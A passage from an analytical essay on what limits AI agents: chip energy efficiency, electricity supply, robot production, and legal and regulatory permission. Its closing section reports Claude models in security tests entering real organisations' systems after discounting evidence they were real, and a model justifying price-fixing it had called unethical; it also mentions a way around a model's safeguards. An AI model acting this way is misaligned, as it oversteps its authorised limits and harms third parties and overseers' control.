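| Brain, if it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | 0.7 |
| Current chip technology | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 |
| Ordinary gates with reliable switches | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 |
| Ordinary gates at the Landauer limit | 10¹⁸ | 5 |
| Ten erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |

The second row uses an estimate by Epoch AI, quoted by Forethought, that current chip technology has room for about a 200-fold improvement. This is the most useful ceiling for forecasts of the next decade because it concerns transistors that manufacturers know how to make. The Climate Brink reports that chips have become about 150 times as efficient since 2016 and that their efficiency doubles about every two years. These figures don't quite agree, since five doublings make only a factor of 32. The switch to less precise numbers probably accounts for much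 of the difference. A further factor of 200 would take about 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one, but precision can't keep falling, since the B300's lowest setting already uses 4 bits per number.

Reversible computing could in principle go below the Landauer limit, which applies only when information is lost. A circuit that keeps its inputs alongside their product loses no information and can run backwards. A reversible computer would work out an answer, copy it, and then undo every step. It would have to erase only the answers it no longer needed.

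Known reversible computing designs save energy by switching slowly. Running at half the speed roughly halves the energy per operation, but doing the same work in the same time then takes twice as many chips. Patel puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour and says that doubling the price of power would raise it to $1.50, so electricity makes up about 10 cents. Halving the speed would save 5 cents of electricity but add $1.30 in other costs. Reversible computing will make little commercial sense until chips become much cheaper relative to power.

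### Other ways to get more from a joule

Better software can reduce the energy a task needs on the same chip. The International Energy Agency's April 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Chips alone account for less than a factor of two of that reduction.

Forethought estimates that software could eventually make each FLOP about 10¹² times as useful. It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that a future model as capable as a person will be trained with 10²⁹ FLOP. Matching human efficiency would then reduce training computation by five orders of magnitude. Better data and learning methods than the brain's might reduce it by another 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15.

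This is the least well supported of the organization's estimates. The largest training runs of 2025 used somewhat more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so starting from them would remove nearly three of the first five orders of magnitude. The other 4 to 10 orders of magnitude rest on judgements about how badly people learn. The estimate also concerns training, whereas a running agent's electricity use depends on inference.

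The power supply for AI could also grow. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity when Forethought made its estimate. Raising that share a hundredfold, and then capturing 3,000 times as much energy with solar panels on Earth, would multiply the supply by 300,000. Panels in space could multiply it by another billion if they captured the sun's entire output. Nothing in physics rules this out, but these figures can't be used to predict how much power a company can get by 2028.

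### How much electricity there is

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, or an average of 55 gigawatts. Consumption grew by 17 percent that year, and by 50 percent at data centres built for AI. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity, and those built for AI to use three times as much as in 2025.

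Agents could quickly change that. If a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, the average draw is one gigawatt. Bahi calculates that twenty short chat answers and ten delegated agent tasks per person per day would take 63 gigawatts, about as much as all data centres in 2026. Chat is a minor part of this, because a billion short answers a day need only 14 megawatts.

Chip supply may already be growing faster than these projections assume. Based on Li and Bye's count of memory shipments, there could be about 33 million GB300-equivalent chips by the end of 2027. Running at 70 percent of full power, they would use about 490 TWh a year, slightly more than the total growth the IEA expects in data-centre consumption between 2025 and 2030. The chip count is rough, but unless it is far too high, either the IEA's projection is too low or many chips will sit idle until more electricity is available.

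The IEA says that equipment shortages make faster growth less likely. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the agency, shows bottlenecks of roughly two to six years for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and chip packaging. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025. Developers who build their own gas plants need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, to cover for machines that are down for repair or maintenance.

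### The American shortage

The gap is widest in the United States. Liu (2026), in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and fall 70 gigawatts short. On-site gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear power would reduce the shortfall to 33 gigawatts. The country's data centres already use about 49 gigawatts, more than the 27 that the forecast implies will be available, so the 97 is probably additional demand. Thirty-three gigawatts would power from 14 million frontier agents at 2,400 watts each to 66 million at 500 watts.

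Liu reports that developers have another 69.6 gigawatts of data centres under construction in the United States and 276.3 gigawatts planned. Many of the planned centres will never be built. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60 percent of projects to miss their one-to-two-year schedules (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*).

Arshad also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that power for data centres has grown by 19 percent a year since 2000, while the grid's capacity has grown by 2 percent. The 19 percent figure is about right for recent years, since data centres' share of American electricity rose from 1.9 percent in 2018 to 4.4 percent in 2023, or about 18 percent a year. It is hard to believe for the whole period, because 25 years of growth at that rate would be a 77-fold increase.

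Many communities don't want data centres nearby. On 3 November 2026, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in a survey that summer 61 percent of adults opposed new ones in their area. Residents have some reason to worry about their electricity bills. Arshad describes a study by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University, who estimate that data centres raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20 percent in the southern Bay Area of California in 2025. Across four grids, data centres paid only 38 percent of the infrastructure costs that their growth caused.

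On-site power can also meet local resistance. In New Mexico, regulators blocked permits for a gas pipeline to a large data centre. In September the cloud company Oracle warned the developer that it would delay payments if the site did not open on time in 2028.

### The case that chips run out first

Patel thinks the United States can add hundreds of gigawatts of power and that chips will be the tighter limit. He argues that the grid must meet demand on the hottest summer afternoon, when it is 10 to 20 percent above average, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the year. If batteries and small power plants covered those few hours, about 20 percent of the roughly 1,000-gigawatt grid, or 200 gigawatts, could go to data centres.

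He also points out that data centres don't need the best generators. Only three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines that everyone wants, but his firm tracks 16 suppliers of gas-powered equipment, including ship engines and converted aircraft engines. These alternatives can cost more than twice as much per kilowatt, but electricity is such a small part of the cost of an H100 that the owner would barely notice. Factories that make chips or the machines for printing them are much harder to expand, because they depend on a few suppliers with decades of specialized knowledge.

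Events since the interview support part of this. According to Liu, Elon Musk's xAI has installed eight generators in Mississippi made from aircraft engines, and an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy says such equipment can get a data centre running in two years. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

Owners will pay more for electricity because it is cheap relative to chips, but paying more does not always secure a permit or win a vote. Patel concedes that the rules for freeing idle grid capacity are difficult and calls labour "a humongous constraint". A 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 400,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. He also says some cloud providers were already delivering less compute than they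 had promised because their data centres were late.

Rising chip rents can't settle whether chips or power is the binding constraint, because a shortage of either would push up the price of a chip that is plugged in. Unused chips and data centre space would be better evidence. Finished chips will pile up in warehouses if power is the constraint, and data centres with a grid connection will stand half empty if chips are. Both can happen at once. A company with a site in Texas may be waiting for memory while another has chips but no permit.

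### A fixed ration and a purchased one

People can't increase their bodies' energy budget. The Hadza walk all day and use no more energy than office workers of the same size. Eating twice as much makes a person gain weight but doesn't double how fast they think. The bodies of the world's 8 billion people use about 800 gigawatts in total, and that figure can grow only as fast as the population does.

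An agent's owner can choose how much energy it gets. When Nvidia's newest rack handled only five requests at once, each request ran five times as fast as when the rack was full. If the rack draws as much power as a GB300 rack and its cooling, each request used up to 35 kilowatts, as much as 350 people get from food. The owner can also give the same power to hundreds of slower agents a moment later, or switch them all off at night.

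This choice is limited to power that is already connected. Once a site has used up its supply, the owner has to wait about two years for converted engines, or up to six for some of the equipment needed for a grid connection. Either wait is long compared with the time it takes to copy a model, but shorter than the two decades a person must be fed before starting work.

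## What can an agent without a body do in the physical world?

An agent without a body cannot pick up a bottle by itself, however many chips and however much electricity it has. To get physical work done, it has to ask or pay people, operate equipment that someone has already connected to a computer, or control a robot. Many projects combine these methods. In the Boston laboratory, GPT-5 designed reactions for connected instruments, while people filled and emptied the machines.

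### Asking or paying people

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and answered customers on the office's messaging system. When the shop needed restocking, Claude emailed Andon Labs, whose employees did the work for an hourly fee.

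The people did what Claude asked, but Claude ran the shop badly. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and told some of them to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to under $800. The main limit in that first month was Claude's judgement, and faster restocking would only have made it lose money sooner. Newer models with better tools mostly made a profit later that year.

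People work at their own speed however fast the agent thinks, and they take in instructions slowly. Even on a busy server rack, an agent writes about nine times as fast as a person speaks, so it could give nine people continuous spoken instructions at once. The agent can't copy good helpers, and the cost of hiring more people rises in proportion to their number. A thousand helpers at $30 an hour cost $1.2 million for a 40-hour week.

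A person unpacking a box will usually notice a wrong bottle and ask about it, which makes people reliable in situations nobody planned for. They may also forget, skip steps or resign. An agent that sees only text has to rely on their report that a shelf is full.

Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three phases of very rapid industrial growth: AI-directed human labour, then robot factories that need no people, then nanotechnology, in which machines build with individual atoms. The argument for the first phase is that some workers achieve much more than others, so human physical labour could be more productive. Suppose the best electricians wire a house in four days and average ones take six. Coaching that closed the gap would raise the average electrician's output by half. That is a large gain for an economy, but it happens only once, and some of the gap comes from manual skill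 built through practice, which advice through an earpiece can't supply.

### Operating connected equipment

An agent can use connected equipment without explaining the task to a person, but its experiments can go only as fast as the equipment runs them. The reactions in Boston took 20 hours to incubate, however quickly GPT-5 could design the next round. A dispenser that takes six minutes to fill a plate can fill only 240 plates a day, no matter how many agents submit designs.

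How much an agent can do by controlling machines depends on how many of them accept commands from software. Most valves, ladders and cupboards have no software interface. An owner can buy more machines that do, which takes money, floor space and technicians.

Connected machines repeat a movement very precisely but handle anything else poorly. Suppose a laboratory line moves 200 plates an hour and one move in 1,000 jams. The line stops about every five hours, so on most nights someone has to log in, like the A-Lab's graduate student. At one jam in 10,000 moves, it would run for about two days between stops. Improving the grippers would therefore increase overnight output more than improving the agent, unless the agent learns to clear jams itself.

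### Controlling a robot

Language models are too slow to control every movement of a robot. A walking robot that adjusts its legs 50 times a second needs a command every 20 milliseconds. In that time, even a lightly loaded rack of Nvidia's newest chips generates only about three tokens per request. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, lasted 5 seconds when it directly controlled a four-legged robot at this rate, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

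Robots therefore divide the work between a language model, which uses the camera image to select where the hand should go next, and a faster program, which calculates the angle of each joint. People similarly cross a room without thinking about their ankles. The fast program has to run on the robot or close to it. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a computer 2,000 kilometres away would alone use up the 20 milliseconds.

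With this arrangement, a model with no special training in robotics can paint with a robot arm. An OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra paintbrushes and an arm that costs about $150, and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the fifth version astonishingly good. But a brushstroke can be a few millimetres out without spoiling a painting. In tests that 虎嗅网 describes, the model put a red block into a bowl 19 times out of 20, but it fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot, which takes more precision, only twice in 20 attempts.

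The robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6 percent. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2 percent, as 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot or unfold a T-shirt in this test. Earlier models had tried to unfold the T-shirt 143 times and failed every time. With 480 attempts in all, chance can't explain the difference between the two averages.

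Physical access also limits robot testing. XDOF can run the 480 attempts in one day on six workstations, which gives each station at most 18 minutes per attempt, even if it works all night. People also have to label the dropped objects and collisions. A company that wants ten times as many trials of a chess program can rent more chips, but for these robot tests it has to buy more robot arms and tables.

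### A humanoid in simulation

Simulation avoids that problem. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models write and run code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice.

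GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing the melody on a toy piano, doing the sum on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Every model also walked the robot to its goal each time without moving a package. These four tasks account for about 40 of Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in about 21 of the other 60 episodes. Nearly every model failed to load a dishwasher, and only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes across all the models. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

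Ten episodes per task are so few that a robot that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten about once in 18 tries. Simulators also have to approximate how cloth folds, how a wet plate slips and how hard a hinge resists, which can make a task easier or harder than it is in a real kitchen. A short simulation also doesn't capture how a robot's motors wear out. GPT-6.2 Astra unfolded a real T-shirt for XDOF, so some of its trouble with laundry may come from the simulated cloth or the three-fingered hands. A simulated success rate also doesn't measure how much damage a failure would do, such as how many plates it would break.

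Tests like these have shown rapid progress since September 2026, though the size of the jump depends on the measure. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines robot benchmarks into an index and finds that the best system's relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. The index compares each system with π0, an older robot-control model, and the best system's odds of beating it are now 104 to 1. A ninefold rise to that level is an increase from about 92 percent of comparisons won to 99 percent.

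Progress has also accelerated on a plainer measure, the share of tasks that a system completes at least 80 percent of the time. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the best system's share was 17 percent in August 2025, 25 percent in August 2026 and 43 percent by November 2026. General language models now take the first two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

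### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

A factory needs a robot to do the same job thousands of times. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. In laboratory tests, it closed a toolbox lid in 93 percent of attempts, while the earlier model always failed. It swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent of attempts, also up from zero, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

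Google DeepMind also tried the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, using Apollo 2 humanoids from the robot maker Apptronik. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the robots picking loose metal brackets out of bins and sorting them into containers. One model kept track of the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96 percent of the time.

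Google did not report the number of attempts, how long each task took or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the 96 percent success rate comes from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could easily be as low as 80 percent. If it comes from 960 in 1,000, the true rate is probably within a point or two of 96 percent.

The success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If a robot places each bracket correctly 96 percent of the time, it fills a container of 20 without a mistake only 44 percent of the time. A reader whom 智东西 quotes likewise objected that on an assembly line the other 4 percent is what counts. A failure matters little if a worker can fix it in ten seconds, but a missing bracket that stops the line may cost more than the robot saves. A trial with one kind of part, even at two plants, can't show how the robot would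 handle cables or oily parts, or whether its fingers would last a year.

### How many robots factories can make

Copying a model that has learned to sort brackets takes minutes, but each copy needs a robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world could be making by the end of 2030 if robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them jumps at the end of 2027. The estimate assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and it mostly leaves out robots that build robots.

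| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Yearly rate by the end of 2030, clearly or probably achievable | More ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate | No estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
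| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | No estimate | No estimate |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth, because going from hundreds to thousands is much easier than going from half a million to a million, and because most buyers want today's humanoids for research or publicity.

The first delay is building new factories. A robot factory in China takes 6 to 9 months to build at best, and usually 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although a company can convert an existing American car plant in 6 to 10 months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 times the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. About 40,000 people would build these factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 would work in them. The world economy could supply that many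 workers, but construction would still take months.

Of all the parts in a humanoid robot, gears limit production the most. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint needs a precision reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for force. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoids could be built by dividing the world's output of each kind of reducer by the number in a robot. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so there are enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They also make 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and a humanoid needs four, which gives the same ceiling. The real ceiling is lower because other buyers need these reducers too.

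Doubling the output of planetary and cycloidal reducers would raise the ceiling to a million humanoids, at which point strain wave gears, the compact kind used in wrists, would run short. The next shortages would be of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure the force on a joint and its angle, at 1.25 million humanoids, and of a type of screw at 1.5 million. These ceilings may be too low because manufacturers publish little about what they make. Robots with dexterous hands like Tesla's current design, which has about 50 actuators per hand, could triple the demand for reducers. However, good software has let robots with simple grippers do precise work, and warehouse work rarely requires very dexterous hands.

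Reducers are easier to make than chips because their tolerances are in micrometres and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold.

At 3 million a year, it would take 11 years to build one humanoid robot for each of the 33 million frontier agents in the lowest of Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2027. Most agents will never need a humanoid, but forecasts of what agents will do in the physical world still need to account for robots being slower to produce than agents.

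### Evidence from wartime factories

Denain and Rivière looked mainly at wars to find out how much a surge in demand can speed up production. For each product, they compared the factors by which yearly output grew before and after the shock. The acceleration in the last column is the second factor divided by the first.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
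| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They took the range from 1.4 to 2.2 as the most comparable and applied it to robots. They expect humanoid production to reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and to be doubling every nine months by then, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 gives 3.5-fold annual growth, which would raise output to about 9 million a year after three years. Multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.5-fold growth, which would raise output to about 34 million. They round these results to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

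Their estimate based on factories and gears is much lower, with 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. The wartime method spreads growth evenly over three years, but much of 2028 would be spent constructing buildings and installing machines, leaving about two years of full-speed production. Things would have to go unusually well to exceed 15 million.

Wars are also an odd comparison because governments could order car factories to make tanks, which no robot company can do. The range excludes the fastest and slowest cases, and even the fastest, synthetic rubber, took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry. But a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract far more investment than tanks did, and Denain and Rivière don't know whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic. I would not rely on the exact range.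 The estimate from parts and buildings is more reliable because a reader can check each step.

### Robots that build robots

Todd (2025) argues in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that lower costs could lead to much faster growth. The price of a humanoid able to do human jobs could fall from $100,000 to under $10,000, he argues, and running it could cost less than $1 an hour. He thinks demand would then reach about a billion humanoids a year, and that converting existing factories, especially car factories, could meet it within five years.

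Todd assumes that costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of production, as they did for solar energy. The cost of a robot would then fall from $100,000 to $10,000 after just over ten doublings, when factories were making about 13 million robots a year, if production starts at 10,000 a year. He notes that the decline in other industries ranges from 5 to 40 percent per doubling. At 5 percent, a robot would still cost about $43,000 when factories were making a billion a year.

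The running cost also depends on what controls the robot. Playground projects that, if recent progress continues, the best system could within a year finish 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark for about $12 each. If such a task takes five minutes, that is $144 an hour. Running a robot for $1 an hour would require a much cheaper model, which falling AI prices may well provide.

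Todd's estimate of a billion humanoids a year is based on the amount of material that passes through factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1.5 tonnes each, which is enough material for nearly 2 billion humanoids of 70 kilograms. Denain and Rivière compare floor space instead. They estimate that a factory makes about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 for cars, so converting every car factory would yield only about 80 million humanoids a year. A billion humanoids would also need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times today's output.

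Robots could make the reducers and build the factories too. In Forethought's second phase, AI-directed robots replace human labour altogether, and the industry's growth no longer depends on how many people it can hire. Suppose that making one robot takes 3,000 hours of work, including its parts and its share of the factory. A robot that works 140 hours a week repays this in 21 weeks. If every robot spends its time making more robots, the number doubles in

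ln 2 × 3,000 / 140 ≈ 15 weeks

If making a robot takes 30,000 hours, doubling the number of robots takes nearly three years. Nobody knows how many hours it would take if robots had to replace the miners, machinists and lorry drivers as well as the assembly-line workers.

The physicist Damon Binder similarly argues that solar power could double within weeks in an economy that machines expand by themselves. His argument depends on the energy payback time, which is how long a panel takes to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. If all the energy goes into making more panels, capacity doubles in 0.69 times the payback time. Today's silicon panels have a payback time of roughly a year, depending on location, so capacity could double in about 36 weeks. Doubling in four weeks would require a payback time of less than six weeks.

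That would require panels that take about a ninth as much energy to make. Much of the energy used to make today's panels goes into purifying and crystallizing silicon, so very thin panels made of other materials might need that little. They tend to wear out sooner, but a panel that lasts only a year is good enough when the stock doubles every month.

Delays slow growth more. If four weeks pass between spending the energy and switching on the new panels, the doubling time rises from four weeks to about six. With a six-month delay, which is how long the fastest Chinese factories take to build, it rises to 14 weeks. The calculation also assumes that the supply of glass, copper, mines and machine tools grows as fast as the number of panels. If copper output takes a year to double, it will limit panel production unless the panels can be made without copper.

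Growth at this speed also could not continue for long. The world has about 3 terawatts of solar panels. If that capacity doubled every four weeks, the panels would cover about four fifths of Earth's land after a year. Binder's result is best read as an estimate of how fast the energy supply could grow once machines can do every step of the work, not of when they will be able to do so.

A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* thinks humanoid robots are nowhere near good enough to replace people. The speaker compares them to Waymo's driverless cars, which work but will still need years to take over most taxi rides because factories and approvals take time. The comparison is fair for the first million robots, which people have to build, but weaker after that because robots, unlike taxis, could build more of themselves. Denain and Rivière also expect robots that build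 robots to shorten their timelines, but only after the first few waves of production.

How much automation can increase production depends mainly on how much of the work still needs people. By Amdahl's law, if people must still do 5 percent of it, each worker can support at most 20 times as much production as before. Further growth depends on hiring more people. The last few percent may include repairing a jammed conveyor, the kind of job robots are currently worst at.

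### Bodies from birth

About 130 million babies are born each year, more than 8,000 times the number of humanoid robots made in 2025. Their bodies grow without manufactured parts, and nearly all of them will grow up able to do chores such as loading a dishwasher. Robots are catching up mechanically. Apollo 2's hand can move in 22 independent ways, according to Gasgoo, compared with about 27 for a human hand. But a human hand also has around 17,000 touch sensors in its skin, and people practise using their hands from infancy.

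A new robot can load a trained model on the day it leaves the factory, whereas a person has to grow up and learn the skill. Copies of one model can also control robots in Hungary and Germany at the same time, while a surgeon can operate in only one city at a time. A surgeon's broken wrist heals in a couple of months. A robot with a broken wrist has to wait for a new reducer, but the agent controlling it can switch to another robot if its owner has a spare.

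## Do laws, institutions and other people limit artificial agents too?

A surgeon who is physically able to operate still needs a licence, a hospital that will employ her and a patient who consents. These are external limits, which other people impose by making laws, refusing to deal with her or punishing her. She also has internal limits, such as the shame she would feel if she operated drunk and her habit of washing her hands even when nobody is watching. External limits apply to an artificial agent mainly through the company that runs it. Training gives a model tendencies that resemble internal limits, but developers find it hard to predict when those tendencies will hold.

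### Acting in somebody else's name

An agent cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name because the law does not treat it as a legal person, an entity that can hold rights and owe duties. Legislatures could change this, since companies are already legal persons despite having no bodies. When an agent orders test tubes, it uses its operator's account, and the operator owes the money. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, which allows two programs to form a contract even if no person has read the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs.

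In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for false information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

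Businesses can also refuse to deal with an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped on Amazon's website for users, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. A website that blocks an agent usually blocks every copy of it, whereas a shop can ban one person without affecting anyone else.

These limits depend on finding the operator. A court can make an airline pay, but it has little power over an agent that somebody runs anonymously on rented chips.

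### How permission sets the pace

In October 2026 Utah agreed to let an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of supervision. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

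Computing speed hardly limits how many patients the system can treat. At 35 tokens a second each, 500 copies of a model could write 500 prescriptions of 1,000 tokens in half a minute. In the first stage, the system can treat only as many patients as the physicians have time to approve. By the last stage, the number of patients can grow without more physicians if the weekly sample stays the same size.

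The stages also give the state time to collect evidence, which builds up only as fast as patients arrive. If none of the first 500 suffers a serious error, the true error rate could be as high as one in 170, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a serious error.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is between two state offices and the two companies behind Nolla Health; the AI system is not a party. The agreement lasts 12 months and waives certain rules only for the services in the companies' proposal, which nobody can amend without written approval from all the parties. The companies may not use their terms of service to avoid liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs.

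Utah added separate pilots that month for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A model permitted to treat only acne is not allowed to treat eczema, even though its medical knowledge may cover both equally well.

Regulators can also suddenly restrict where an artificial agent may operate. Waymo, whose driverless cars carry passengers in 15 American cities, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later, on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.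 Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. The restriction stays until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

California barred Waymo's whole fleet from the state's freeways because the cars run the same software and are likely to repeat the same mistake. When a human driver strays into roadworks, the state may take her licence, but it doesn't stop other people from driving. The order covered only California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban came even though Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers are. An average over all its driving reveals little about freeway construction zones, where the regulator saw the danger.

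The American government acted even faster against two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In a letter received on 12 June 2026, it ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The government gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

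The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). For 19 days, permission was the binding constraint on both models, and more chips would not have let customers run either one. Customers could still run agents on Anthropic's other models or a competitor's. The order may leave a lasting burden, however. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

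### Trained tendencies in place of conscience

People follow many norms without anyone enforcing them. Most of the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments even paid to punish free riders they would never meet again. A model has no childhood in which to learn such habits, so developers try to instill them by training it on examples of good conduct and on documents that describe how it should act, and by rewarding it for behaving well in practice tasks.

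These tendencies can fail under pressure from a task. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Some models discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real. Another recognized that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that it was part of the exercise.

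Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies carrying on. In an experiment that supports the claim of bias, researchers took the evidence one model had seen during its incident and showed it to fresh copies of that model, piece by piece and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. In a separate business test, another model justified taking part in price-fixing after it had called the practice unethical. People also reason this way when they badly want to finish something.

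Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe. In a simulated replication, newer models took harmful actions much less often, but still at rates the company calls concerning. The models in the incidents ran without the safeguards of released products, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would misbehave. Anthropic also found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or had pursued goals of their own. The incidents do show, however, that a model can describe a rule correctly and then reason its way around it.

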